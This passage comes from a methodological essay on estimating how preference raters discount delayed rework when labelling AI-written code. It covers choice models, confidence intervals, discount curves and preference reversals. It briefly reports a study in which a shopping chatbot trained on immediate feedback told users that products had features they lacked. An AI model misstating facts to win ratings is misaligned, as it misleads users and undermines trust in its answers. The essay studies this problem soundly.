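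If the side effects add the same amount to the log-odds of both informed groups, the researcher can subtract them:

| Share choosing B after the placebo note | Corrected weight of rework in three months | Corrected share who notice unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.45 | 14% |
| 54% | 0.42 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.27 | 32% |

Without a correction, the hint makes raters look more patient than they are, because it accounts for a larger share of the smaller effect. It also makes them seem to notice flaws less often than they do. The correction may be too large if raters don't believe the supplier's promise, because they would then be avoiding a cost they consider real.

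Allcott and Taubinsky used other checks that would also work with raters. Half of their treatment group also read about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, which should have weakened any impression that the researchers wanted to sell them. The cost information raised this group's valuation by $2.14, compared with about $2.49 for the other half, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants gave widely varying answers when asked what the study was for. Those who generally adapt quickly to others' expectations did not respond more strongly to the information.

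These checks can't show that a disclosure only informs. Allcott and Taubinsky describe the assumption that it does as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Their control screens were neutral, so they could detect the effect of reading something extra but not of drawing attention to energy costs. The placebo note about the fifth column is a stricter test because it draws attention to the same feature of the same script.

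### Developers who keep code they know is flawed

Non-experimental evidence suggests that people both miss flaws and knowingly accept them. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other online sources about people who have AI write software with little review of the code. Of the 114 passages they extracted about the code's quality, they classified 68% as "fast but flawed". According to Fawzy and colleagues, these developers accepted flaws in order to work quickly, and kept code that ran but that they knew would cause trouble later.

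This resembles a rater who reads about the fifth column and still picks script A, but knowing that AI code tends to have flaws is different from knowing about a particular flaw and the hours it will take to fix. Many of the developers were also building prototypes. Someone who plans to delete the code on Friday has no later work to discount, so even a perfectly patient person would make the same choice. The review could separate these cases only if the sources had recorded how long each developer expected to keep the code.

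The same sources contain many accounts of people who could not have known what they were accepting. Of 132 passages about checking code, Fawzy and colleagues classified 36% as skipping tests and review, 18% as trusting the output without verifying it, and 29% as manual testing or edits. One article could supply several passages, so these percentages don't show how many developers knew about the flaws in their code. Fawzy and colleagues also searched specifically for people who review little, which probably makes missed flaws more common in their sources than among programmers in general.

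## Estimating the discount from pairwise labels

Suppose informed raters have chosen between the two price-file scripts, with the rework due today, in 30 days or in 180 days. To turn their votes into a discount function, the researcher records each choice as a row of numbers, fits a logistic model, and divides the coefficient for each later date by the coefficient for today. (All figures for the scripts are again illustrative.)

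### Coding the choices and fitting the model

Each row gives the extra hours that script B takes to set up (S), the hours of rework that script A causes on each date (H₀, H₃₀ and H₁₈₀), and the rater's choice.

| S | H₀ | H₃₀ | H₁₈₀ | Choice | Probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | A | 0.55 |

The probabilities come from the choice model, which now has a separate term for each date:

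ln[P / (1 − P)] = c·S + b₀·H₀ + b₃₀·H₃₀ + b₁₈₀·H₁₈₀

P is the chance of choosing script A. The table uses c = 1.00, b₀ = −0.50, b₃₀ = −0.35 and b₁₈₀ = −0.20. With these coefficients, the chance of seeing all three choices is 0.62 × 0.41 × 0.55, or about 0.14. This product is the likelihood. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make it as large as possible for the whole dataset. Software works with its logarithm, which is easier to handle:

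ln L = Σ [y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 if the rater chose script A and 0 otherwise. Developers fit reward models the same way. Knox and colleagues explain that developers minimize a cross-entropy loss, which is this sum with its sign reversed.

Suppose the fit to the whole dataset gives the four coefficients above. When the scripts take equally long to set up, an hour of rework today lowers script A's share of the vote from 50% to 38%. The share is 41% if the hour comes in 30 days instead, and 45% if it comes in 180 days.

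### Dividing by the immediate coefficient

Each rework coefficient combines three things. In the notation of the choice model, b₀ is −s·m and b₃₀ is −s·m·d(30), where s is how consistently raters choose and m is the weight they give to rework today. Dividing one by the other leaves only the discount function:

d(30) = b₃₀ / b₀ = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

The same calculation gives d(180) = 0.40.

A second group of raters who are half as consistent but otherwise identical would have coefficients of −0.25, −0.175 and −0.10. The ratios would still be 0.70 and 0.40, but someone comparing the two groups' coefficients directly might conclude that the second group cares half as much about rework. Davis, Burton and Kragt give examples of published papers that misread coefficients in this way in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*.

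The noise cancels only if it is the same at every date. Enke and colleagues found that with longer delays, people's valuations varied more and people felt less sure of them. If s were 20% lower for rework in 180 days, a true weight of 0.50 would look like 0.40. The researcher can correct for this by varying script B's set-up time at every date and estimating c separately for each date. With c = 1.00 for today and 0.80 for 180 days, the corrected weight is (0.20/0.80) / (0.50/1.00) = 0.50.

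### From weights to a discount function

If raters discounted exponentially, both weights would give the same daily rate. Instead, −ln(0.70)/30 is about 1.2% a day and −ln(0.40)/180 is about 0.5%.

The beta-delta model can fit a falling discount rate. Dividing one weight by the other removes β and gives 0.40/0.70 = δ^150, so δ is about 0.996 a day. Then β = 0.70/δ^30, or about 0.78.

Two parameters can match almost any two weights, so this exact fit is no evidence for the model. A hyperbola with an adjustable exponent, (1 + kt)^−q, also fits exactly, with k = 0.046 and q = 0.41. Telling the two curves apart requires a third delay. *TestBED* (2026), an open-source toolkit for designing experiments, includes a discounting task with adjustable exponents.

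| Delay | Beta-delta | Hyperbola with exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 7 days | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 30 days | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90 days | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 180 days | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A short delay is a better test because the curves differ by 0.20 at one day and 0.13 at one week, but by only 0.05 at 90 days.

### How many comparisons the estimate needs

Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 comparisons for each date, all with one hour of rework and equal set-up times. The standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(n·P·(1 − P)), which is about 0.065 for today and 0.064 for 30 days. The delta method, a standard approximation, combines them:

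SE(w) ≈ √(SE₃₀² + w²·SE₀²) / |b₀| ≈ 0.16

This version assumes that different raters judged each date. If the same people judged both, the formula also needs the covariance between the coefficients.

The 95% confidence interval for the 30-day weight runs from 0.39 to 1.01, so we can't quite rule out that raters have no discount over a month. The estimate of β is even less precise, with a standard error of about 0.21. Reducing the error in the 30-day weight to 0.05 takes about 10,000 comparisons per date.

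Increasing the rework in each pair from one hour to four greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed for the same precision. With four hours, 1,000 comparisons per date give a standard error of about 0.05, assuming that four hours count four times as much as one. With ten hours, the error rises to about 0.07, because fewer than 1% of raters choose script A when the rework is due today, and near-unanimous votes carry little information.

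The delta method can also mislead when the immediate coefficient is close to zero. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) analyzes this problem. Fieller's method avoids the delta method's approximation by finding every weight w for which b₃₀ − w·b₀ could plausibly be zero. With 1,000 comparisons per date, its interval is 0.43 to 1.07, close to the delta method's. With 100, its interval is −0.1 to 4.1, while the delta method gives −0.3 to 1.7, which greatly understates how large the weight could be.

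In simulations for *Ratios* (2007), Fieller's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) recommends a bias-corrected delta method because it is simpler and performed comparably in most cases. Fieller's is the safer choice for discounting, since raters who care little about the owner's time will have a small immediate coefficient.

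These calculations assume that all comparisons are independent. If each rater judges ten pairs for one date, and a rater's answers have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 comparisons provide as much information as about 530 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.22. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that shared working conditions could also make different raters' answers correlated. It also warns that available datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, which researchers need to correct for repeated answers by the same person.

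### Patient and impatient raters in the same data

Mixing patient and impatient raters could by itself produce the weights in the worked example. If half the raters discount at a constant 0.13% a day and the other half at a constant 2.75%, their average weight is 0.70 at 30 days and 0.40 at 180 days. By 180 days the impatient half gives the rework almost no weight, so nearly all of the average comes from the patient half. A beta-delta model fitted to these averages would give β = 0.78, even though no rater has present bias.

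The hyperbola in the table can arise in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers one person who faces a constant but unknown risk of losing a reward. If the person's beliefs about that risk follow a gamma distribution, the expected discount function is hyperbolic. The mathematics is the same for a group whose constant discount rates follow a gamma distribution. Gamma-distributed rates averaging 1.9% a day, with most raters well below that and a few far above it, would produce exactly the hyperbola with k = 0.046 and q = 0.41.

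A one-week delay would again help, because the half-and-half group would give rework a week away an average weight of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for raters who all have a β of 0.78.

Pooling raters' labels matters for training as well as measurement. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that adding up the preferences of people with different discount rates produces present bias. In their experiments, three-quarters of the people choosing on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. A reward model fitted to everyone's labels combines preferences in a similar way, so it could learn present bias from raters who have none.

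With enough answers from each rater, the researcher can estimate each rater's discounting separately, as Enke and colleagues did. When each rater answers only a few questions, a hierarchical model is more practical. It estimates a discount rate and a level of consistency for each rater, and assumes that these vary around group averages. *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (2025) fits models of this kind to delay-discounting data, estimating each person's rate along with the average log rate.

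The model pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the average. Suppose one rater's answers alone give a 30-day weight of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.30, while the group averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15 between raters. The model would estimate that rater's weight at about 0.62. Each rater needs to judge several dates, or the model can't distinguish an impatient rater from one who cares little about rework on any date.

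### Careless answers and the order of options

Some raters answer at random. Knox and colleagues describe a model that allows for this, in which a share g of answers are coin flips:

P′ = (1 − g)·P + g/2

An earlier study they cite, by Christiano and colleagues, assumed that g was 10%, while Knox and colleagues estimated it from their data.

If 10% of answers are random and the researcher ignores this, the estimated 30-day weight stays at 0.70 with one hour of rework per pair, because both coefficients shrink by about a tenth and their ratio barely changes. The estimate rises to 0.73 with four hours and 0.88 with ten. Almost everyone who is paying attention rejects script A when it needs ten hours of rework, whether today or in 30 days, so most of the votes for A on both dates are random. A researcher who uses large differences in rework to reduce the number of comparisons should therefore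 include the rate of random answers, g, in the model.

Removing inconsistent raters is riskier. Enke and colleagues found that about 60% of repeated valuations differed from the original, so a strict rule would exclude most of the sample. A researcher also should not use Horter and colleagues' method of giving less weight to labels that seem biased. It counts hyperbolic discounting as a bias, so it could remove the pattern the researcher wants to measure.

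A preference for one side of the screen can distort the estimated discount more than random answers can. Suppose raters lean toward the left-hand script by 0.20 in log-odds, and script A is always on the left. With one hour of rework, the three effects become −0.30, −0.15 and zero, and the weights fall from 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.50 and zero. Randomizing which script appears on the left lets the researcher estimate the lean as a separate term. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares the choices of language models and people, asks some of its questions about money and delay twice, with the options in random order.

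### Whether four hours count four times as much as one

The model assumes that the burden of rework rises linearly with the hours spent. This may be wrong, because much of the annoyance could come from having to reopen the script at all, in which case the fourth hour adds less than the first.

If the burden of rework isn't proportional to the hours, the ratio is affected only when the researcher uses different amounts of rework at different dates. Suppose the burden of h hours is h^0.8, so that four hours count about three times as much as one. If the pairs for today had one hour of rework and those for 180 days had four, a true weight of 0.40 would look like 0.30. Fitting separate terms for one, two and four hours shows whether a straight line fits well enough.

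Curvature distorts the estimate more when the researcher infers the weight from how much work raters accept today. A rater with the same h^0.8 burden and a true 30-day weight of 0.70, who will do all the work, would accept only 2.6 hours today to avoid four hours in a month. The researcher would infer a weight of 0.64 and conclude that the rater is more impatient than they are.

### Choosing the next pair from earlier answers

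Discounting researchers often choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. With the coefficients from the worked example, four hours of rework in 30 days lower the log-odds of choosing script A by 1.4, and 1.4 extra hours of set-up for script B cancel this out. A rater who fits the average is then equally likely to choose either script, so the researcher learns more from the answer than from one that was easy to predict. If the rater picks script A, they probably give the rework less weight than expected, and the next question offers script B with a shorter set-up.

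Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, tested a method that chooses each question to most reduce uncertainty about a person's discount rate. They compared it with a staircase, which raises or lowers the immediate payment after each answer, halving the step each time. On their first visit, 58 college students took each test twice, choosing between hypothetical payments now and $800 later. Repeated estimates from the adaptive method reached an agreement of 0.9 (1 would be perfect) after seven questions, while those from the staircase had not reached it after 42.

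The method also worked with 808 Mechanical Turk workers, who are probably more like paid annotators than the students are. It reached the same level of agreement in 11 questions, but each worker's rate was almost three times as uncertain as each student's. Raters would probably need more time per question than these participants did, because they have to read two scripts as well as a date.

Calculating the best next question can be slow. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) trains a neural network beforehand so that it can choose questions immediately during the experiment. On a task with 20 questions about choosing between money now and money later, it outperformed a fixed questionnaire and earlier adaptive methods. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains the network further partway through the experiment, using the person's answers so far, and improves on the original method.

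*Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress* uses a simpler rule, a six-question task in which the immediate payment is always half the delayed one and only the delay changes. The task estimates the delay at which the payment loses half its value, which is easier to interpret than δ. For the beta-delta curve in the worked example, that delay is about 120 days.

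Adaptive questions have two drawbacks. The most informative questions are often the hardest, and Ahn and colleagues warn that a long run of them can tire or frustrate people, so they mixed in some easy ones. Most of these methods also assume a particular discount function, so an algorithm built around a hyperbola may never select the questions that would show the hyperbola is wrong. Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues (2016), in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting*, address this by choosing questions that help to compare several functions. It would be sensible to ask every rater a few fixed questions at each delay and choose the rest adaptively.

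Response times can also help estimate the discount, since people tend to take longer when two options seem equally good. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimated discount factors for 100 decision-makers, both from choices alone and with response times added. Adding response times raised the estimate for almost 90% of them, which suggests that choices alone slightly overstate impatience. Response times would be harder to use with scripts, because a slow answer may only mean that the rater read the code carefully.

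### Price lists and time budgets

Economists usually measure discounting with methods that collect more information from each person than a single choice between two options. In a price list, people choose between a sooner and a later payment in each row, and the sooner payment gets smaller from row to row. The row where they switch gives a range for their discount factor. A price list for the scripts would raise script B's extra set-up time by half an hour per row. If a rater picks script B at 1 hour but script A at 1.5 hours, the rater counts four hours of later rework as between 1 and 1.5 hours today.

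A time budget lets people choose a mix of sooner and later outcomes. Augenblick and colleagues, for example, had participants divide tasks between two weeks. For the scripts, raters could choose how many of six suppliers' files the program reads by column heading. Each file handled this way would take extra time to set up today and save rework later.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013), in *On Measuring Time Preferences*, used both price lists and time budgets with the same students and analyzed data from 58 of them. The price lists alone gave a discount rate of 102% a year, assuming that $20 is worth exactly twice as much to someone as $10. When the researchers instead estimated the curvature of the students' utility from their choices between gambles, the rate fell to 47%. The time budgets, which measure curvature from the timing choices themselves, gave rates between 63% and 74%, depending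 on the statistical method.

Andreoni and colleagues then used each set of estimates to predict the students' other answers. The group estimates from the time budgets correctly predicted 81% of the price-list choices, as many as the price-list estimates did. The estimates from the price lists and gambles combined correctly predicted only 3% of the time-budget choices. The gambles implied that people would spread their money across both dates, but 88% of the students' choices put everything on one date. Attitudes to risk therefore seem a poor guide to how people value hours of work at different times.

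| Method | What the rater does | What one answer shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise labels | Chooses one of two scripts | Whether the weight is probably above or below one value | Needs many answers |
| Price list | Chooses a script on each row | A range for the weight | The choice of rows can influence answers, and some people switch more than once |
| Time budget | Chooses how many files to protect | A preferred trade-off, with some information about curvature | Needs intermediate scripts, and most people may choose all or none |

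Adaptive questions can also improve time budgets, as Imai and Camerer (2016) showed in simulations and online experiments. But pairwise labels should remain the main source of data, because developers train on them. Giving some raters a price list would be a useful check. If the resulting 30-day weight were far from 0.70, the task itself would probably be influencing the answer.

### Reporting the result

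Researchers often compare discount functions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better. *Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity*, for example, reports average scores of 130.1 for exponential discounting, 111.5 for hyperbolic and 106.5 for beta-delta.

The model comparison would be less decisive in the worked example. With 1,000 one-hour comparisons per date, a constant rate of about 0.5% a day fits the three coefficients nearly as well as the beta-delta model does, and its BIC is better by about seven points. The apparent fall from 1.2% to 0.5% could easily be chance. With 10,000 comparisons per date, a significance test would reject the constant rate (p ≈ 0.002), but its BIC would still be better by about one point.

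A report of an estimate should include:

- **The weight at each delay, with its interval.** In the example, these are 0.70 (0.43 to 1.07) at 30 days and 0.40 (0.15 to 0.71) at 180 days, using Fieller's method with 1,000 comparisons per date.
- **The original coefficients and their covariances**, so that others can recalculate the ratios.
- **The design**, including the hours of rework, the set-up times, who does the work, what raters knew about the flaw, and how the researcher chose each question.
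- **The number of raters as well as comparisons**, and how the intervals account for several answers from one person.
- **The assumed discount function**, with the unit of time for every rate.
- **A comparison with at least one other function**, preferably using a delay that played no part in the fit.
- **The variation between raters**, including whether a mixture of constant discount rates would explain the average curve.
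- **The treatment of careless answers, screen position and curvature**, with the weights before and after each correction.

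## Comparing judgments at delivery with judgments after the consequences

The estimates so far come from choices that raters make before anything has gone wrong. A researcher could instead wait until the supplier has inserted the new column and the owner has spent four hours on repairs, and then ask the same raters which price-file script they prefer. If many of those who chose script A at delivery now prefer script B, they may have been impatient at delivery. They may also have learned something since, or have had no firm preference either time. (All figures for the scripts are illustrative.)

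### What counts as a reversal

A preference reversal occurs when a rater changes which of two outputs they prefer. A rater who lowers script A's score from 5 to 4 but still prefers it to script B has not reversed. Group totals can hide reversals. If 60% of raters prefer script A at delivery and 60% prefer it after the consequences, 15% of raters may have switched from A to B while another 15% switched from B to A.

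| Cause of a reversal | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The rater learns that script A depends on the fifth column | Tell raters about the flaw at delivery and ask again at once |
| Passage of time | Extra set-up that seemed acceptable a month ahead is now due today | Ask again on the day, with no new facts |
| Noise | The rater barely cares which script wins | Repeat the question when nothing has changed |

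Present bias can push raters toward the flawed script as time passes. In the earlier example with both dates moved, a present-biased rater preferred script B when its three extra hours of set-up were a month away. When the set-up was due that day, the rater picked script A, which left four hours of rework for the following month.

Once both costs are in the past, the rater may wish they had chosen B, because A's four hours of rework is more than B's three hours of set-up. A steady discounter could feel the same regret, so the regret doesn't imply present bias. If they gave the rework a weight of 0.7, it would count as only 2.8 hours when the set-up was due, and they would choose A. A discount function describes how people weigh future costs, not past ones. To test for present bias, the researcher should therefore ask again when the work is about to start, as well as after it is over.

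### Delay and the passage of time

The timing experiments described earlier ask raters about different delays on a single day. People's answers may not predict what they will choose when the later date arrives. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) tested this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, when the $100 was available immediately, they chose again without seeing their earlier answers.

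Each student's choices show three amounts that would persuade them to wait a week: one for a wait that starts today, one for a wait that starts in four weeks, and one for that same later wait when they choose again four weeks later. Halevy defines three properties, each by whether two of these amounts match.

| Property | Amounts that match |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Waiting from today, and the later wait as judged in advance |
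| Time consistency | The later wait as judged in advance, and as judged on the day |
| Time invariance | Waiting from today, and the later wait as judged on the day |

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A student has textbook present bias if they ask for $104 to wait from today, $102 when asked in advance about a later wait, and $104 when asked again on the day that later wait begins. This student is time-invariant but neither stationary nor time-consistent.

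Only 3 of the 117 students in the main analysis fit that pattern. Another 25 gave the same answer for both delays at the first sitting but a different one a month later, so a single-day study would have missed their inconsistency. Another 15 gave different answers for the two delays at first but kept to their advance choices when the day came. A single-day study would have wrongly predicted that they would change their minds.

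Of the 61 time-inconsistent students, 37 had become less patient on the day and 24 more patient, a split that chance could explain. Eighteen of the 37 had taken every immediate payment in at least one set of choices about $100, and Halevy suggests that such students were short of cash. Similarly, a rater who is short of time in an unusually busy week might reject extra set-up.

In these counts, a difference of one dollar is inconsistent. Allowing for that much imprecision raises the consistent share from 48% to almost 60%. The students were choosing money, and Augenblick and colleagues found more present bias in choices about work than in choices about money. Halevy questions that comparison because the participants in Augenblick's study made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. A study of raters should use the same setting and screen for both judgments.

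### Why one-way switching is not enough

When most switching goes in one direction, researchers often take it as evidence of present bias. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could produce these figures.

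Suppose that on four days out of five, people like the unhealthy snack better by 1 point. On the fifth, they have overeaten and like the healthy one better by 5 points. Anyone who doesn't know in advance which kind of day it will be should plan on the healthy snack, because 0.8 × 1 is less than 0.2 × 5. If 38% of people don't know and 62% do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day itself, everyone knows, and 20% choose it. All the switches are toward the unhealthy snack, even though nobody has present bias.

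The scripts could produce the same pattern even if raters are perfectly patient. If script B takes an hour longer to set up, and each supplier has a 20% chance of inserting a column that causes four hours of rework with script A, the expected rework is 0.8 hours. That is less than the extra hour of setup, so a patient rater chooses script A. Afterwards, the 20% of raters whose supplier inserted a column prefer script B, and none switch from B to A.

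Strack and Taubinsky prove that the problem is general. With two scripts, switching rules out consistent preferences only if everyone who chose script A in advance prefers script B later. The same holds for a range of options, such as how much work to do today, if each person has one favorite and likes options less the further they are from it. Some pair of options would have to reverse order every time, and Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment with that result.

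The size of the bias is equally hard to determine. In one of their examples, a person plans to split some work evenly between two dates, but on the first date chooses to do 45% of it on average. Depending on what the person learns and when, these choices fit values of β from 0.15 to 8.17. Augenblick and colleagues found similar percentages, so their β estimate of 0.888 depends on an assumption about what participants learned between the two decisions.

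One solution is to have people price the options in something whose value to them doesn't change between the two judgments. Strack and Taubinsky show in the published version of their paper (2026) that this makes it possible to identify time inconsistency. For example, a researcher could ask raters, a month ahead and again on the day, how large a bonus, payable in a year, would persuade them to do three extra hours of set-up. Some raters will be busier than expected on the day and others less busy, but the average answer will stay the same if raters are consistent and predict their workload correctly on average. If they ask for an average of $45 a month ahead and $60 on the day, β is 45/60, or 0.75. Consistent raters who habitually underestimate how busy they will be could give the same answers, so the study should also record raters' predictions of their workload.

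### An informed judgment between the two ratings

To separate new information from the passage of time, the researcher can add an informed delivery judgment. Raters choose once without help and again after reading the note about script A's flaw and its later cost. The after-consequence judgment comes three months later. If the scripts take equally long to set up, the results might look like this:

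| Judgment | Share preferring script B |
|---|---|
| At delivery, unaided | 52% |
| At delivery, informed | 64% |
| After the rework | 78% |

Of the 26-percentage-point rise between the first and last judgments, 12 points appear as soon as raters read the note, before any time has passed. Without the judgment made at that point, a researcher could mistake the whole rise for impatience. The remaining 14 points are what we would expect if raters stopped discounting the rework once the delay was over. In the earlier experiment on missed flaws, 78% of raters also chose script B when the note said the rework was due that day. Noise and reactions to the outcome itself could also contribute to those 14 points.

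The note has to be accurate. If it gives a repair time of four hours and the repair takes six, the last judgment partly reflects the two unexpected extra hours. Some raters should also skip the informed judgment, in case making it changes the judgment they give three months later.

A forecast made at delivery can't replace a judgment made after the consequences. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice, first by what the person would most want to receive at that moment and then by what would most help in the longer run. Comparing the two rankings can show where people see a conflict between comfort and usefulness, but the second ranking is a forecast, so it leaves out any flaw the rater overlooked.

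### Shoppers who learned what they had bought

In a study of shopping chatbots with 200 participants and 10 scenarios, Liang and colleagues compared ratings given before and after an outcome. For example, a participant might need 8K resolution but be unable to see which of three televisions had it without asking the chatbot. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome.

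Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. A return counted as regret.

| Training of the chatbot | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

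The first ratings are almost identical even though one chatbot gave much worse advice. In examples from Liang and colleagues, the model trained on immediate feedback says that products have features they lack. The similar ratings are good evidence that ratings at delivery can miss a serious flaw.

But the drop of 1.09 points does not estimate a discount rate. Participants finished the whole study in a median of just under five minutes, so hardly any time passed between the two ratings. In between, some of them learned that their television didn't have 8K resolution, which would have disappointed a perfectly patient shopper just as much. An informed delivery judgment would have shown this directly, because shoppers who knew the true resolution before buying would presumably have rated the advice poorly straight away.

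A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers whose preferences trained both chatbots, so the study also doesn't show that human labels produced the worse one. Liang and colleagues checked this simulated rater against people in 10 scenarios, with 30 participants judging each. In every scenario, the model agreed with the majority about which of two stores was better. This suggests that it matches typical preferences, but a majority vote hides how much individual raters disagree.

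Researchers who want to use real outcomes have to decide how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judgment can miss when it covers outcomes only up to a certain date. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, for example, outcomes more than a year away could account for up to 25% of the largest possible difference between two outputs. The calculation requires a discount factor, which they assume rather than measure.

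### Chatbot users who rated answers again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied people's everyday use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Eight participants used a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and asked users to rate the answers on a five-point scale. For 71 of them, it also collected a second rating, an average of 44 hours after the first.

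| Quality rated | Lower the second time | Higher the second time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 32 | 8 | .045 |
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | .083 |

Only the change in trust reached the usual 5% threshold. If the tests of the five qualities were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 23%.

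The p-values seem surprisingly high given the counts. If all the ratings were independent, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would be overwhelming evidence. But the 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people, and one person who became more critical could account for many of the falls. The usual approximation for the Wilcoxon test, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues used, gives exactly .068 when four people all move in the same direction. They may therefore have averaged each user's ratings before testing, which would be sensible. If they did, the evidence comes from only a handful of people.

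The extension requested a second rating when the user opened an email in Gmail on the same topic as an earlier conversation. The email and the conversation also had to share more than half of their combined distinct words. This trigger is only a rough sign that someone acted on the advice. A shop's newsletter might trigger a request because it contains the right words, while a user who followed a recipe would probably get no email about it. Homework made up 69% of the captured events, so the results may not generalize well to other kinds of advice.

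Timing is another weakness of the email trigger. A hotel confirmation arrives when the user books, possibly weeks before they find out whether the room is any good. Many of the second ratings could therefore come before the consequences that matter most.

Interviews suggest that new information caused some of the changes. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned from a colleague that it had been repealed. Another raised an accuracy rating after reading several papers. A third said that the repeated surveys had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with them, so taking part may have changed some ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of better judgment from those of changed expectations or hindsight bias.

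### Counting switches in both directions

Neither study asked people to choose between the same two outputs twice, so neither measured preference reversals. Suppose a researcher asks 200 informed raters to choose between two scripts, once at delivery and once after the rework. The scripts take equally long to set up, and script B is the clean output.

| Choice at delivery | Later prefers script B | Later prefers script A | Total |
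|---|---|---|---|
| Script B | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Script A | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Script B's share rises from 55% to 70%. The 130 raters who gave the same answer twice don't help to show whether opinion moved in one direction, so McNemar's test uses only the 70 who switched:

(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) ≈ 12.9

If switches in both directions were equally likely, a value this large would occur about three times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise runs from about 7 to 23 points. Both figures assume each rater judges only one pair. If the same people judge several, the researcher should resample whole raters when calculating the interval, or it will be too narrow.

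If the researcher follows up with every rater, noise alone would produce roughly equal numbers of switches in each direction. Following up only with raters who first chose the flawed script would bias the result. Even if raters picked at random, half of that group would choose the clean script the second time, and all of the switching would seem to favor it.

A repeat-rating control measures how often raters switch without a reason. Another 200 informed raters answer the same question twice, about a week apart, before the supplier has done anything. If 24 switch to script B and 20 switch away from it, script B gains two percentage points. Subtracting this from the original 15 points leaves 13, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 23. The control pair should appear among many others the second time, because raters who remember their first answer may repeat it.

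*Variable time preference* describes how random variation in patience can combine with attention, memory and valuation to shift behavior in a consistent direction. According to *Noisy Time Preference*, exponential discounting with a fluctuating discount factor can produce choices that researchers usually attribute to hyperbolic discounting. Mathematically, combining one person's choices from patient and impatient days is the same as pooling patient and impatient raters. The repeat-rating group can reveal such fluctuations, because raters whose patience varies would often contradict their earlier ratings when nothing else had changed.

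Raters who leave before the second judgment could change the result too. In Halevy's main experiment, 130 of the 149 students returned, and those who left had given similar first answers to those who stayed. Comparing first answers is less reassuring in a study of rework, because the rework may cause raters to leave.

Suppose the study began with 250 raters, only the 200 in the table returned, and 28 of the missing 50 had chosen script B at delivery. If all 28 would have switched to A and the other 22 would have kept their choice, script B's gain across all 250 raters would be about one point. If the 28 would have kept their choice and the other 22 would all have switched to B, the gain would be 21 points. These assumptions are extreme, but they show why a bonus for returning, whatever the rater's answer, may be more useful than recruiting extra people at the start.

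### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing how a decision turned out can distort how people judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

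Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. The students knew the 8% risk in both versions, so a changed estimate of the odds can't easily explain the gap.

Many of the students remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The outcome shifted ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and still by 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

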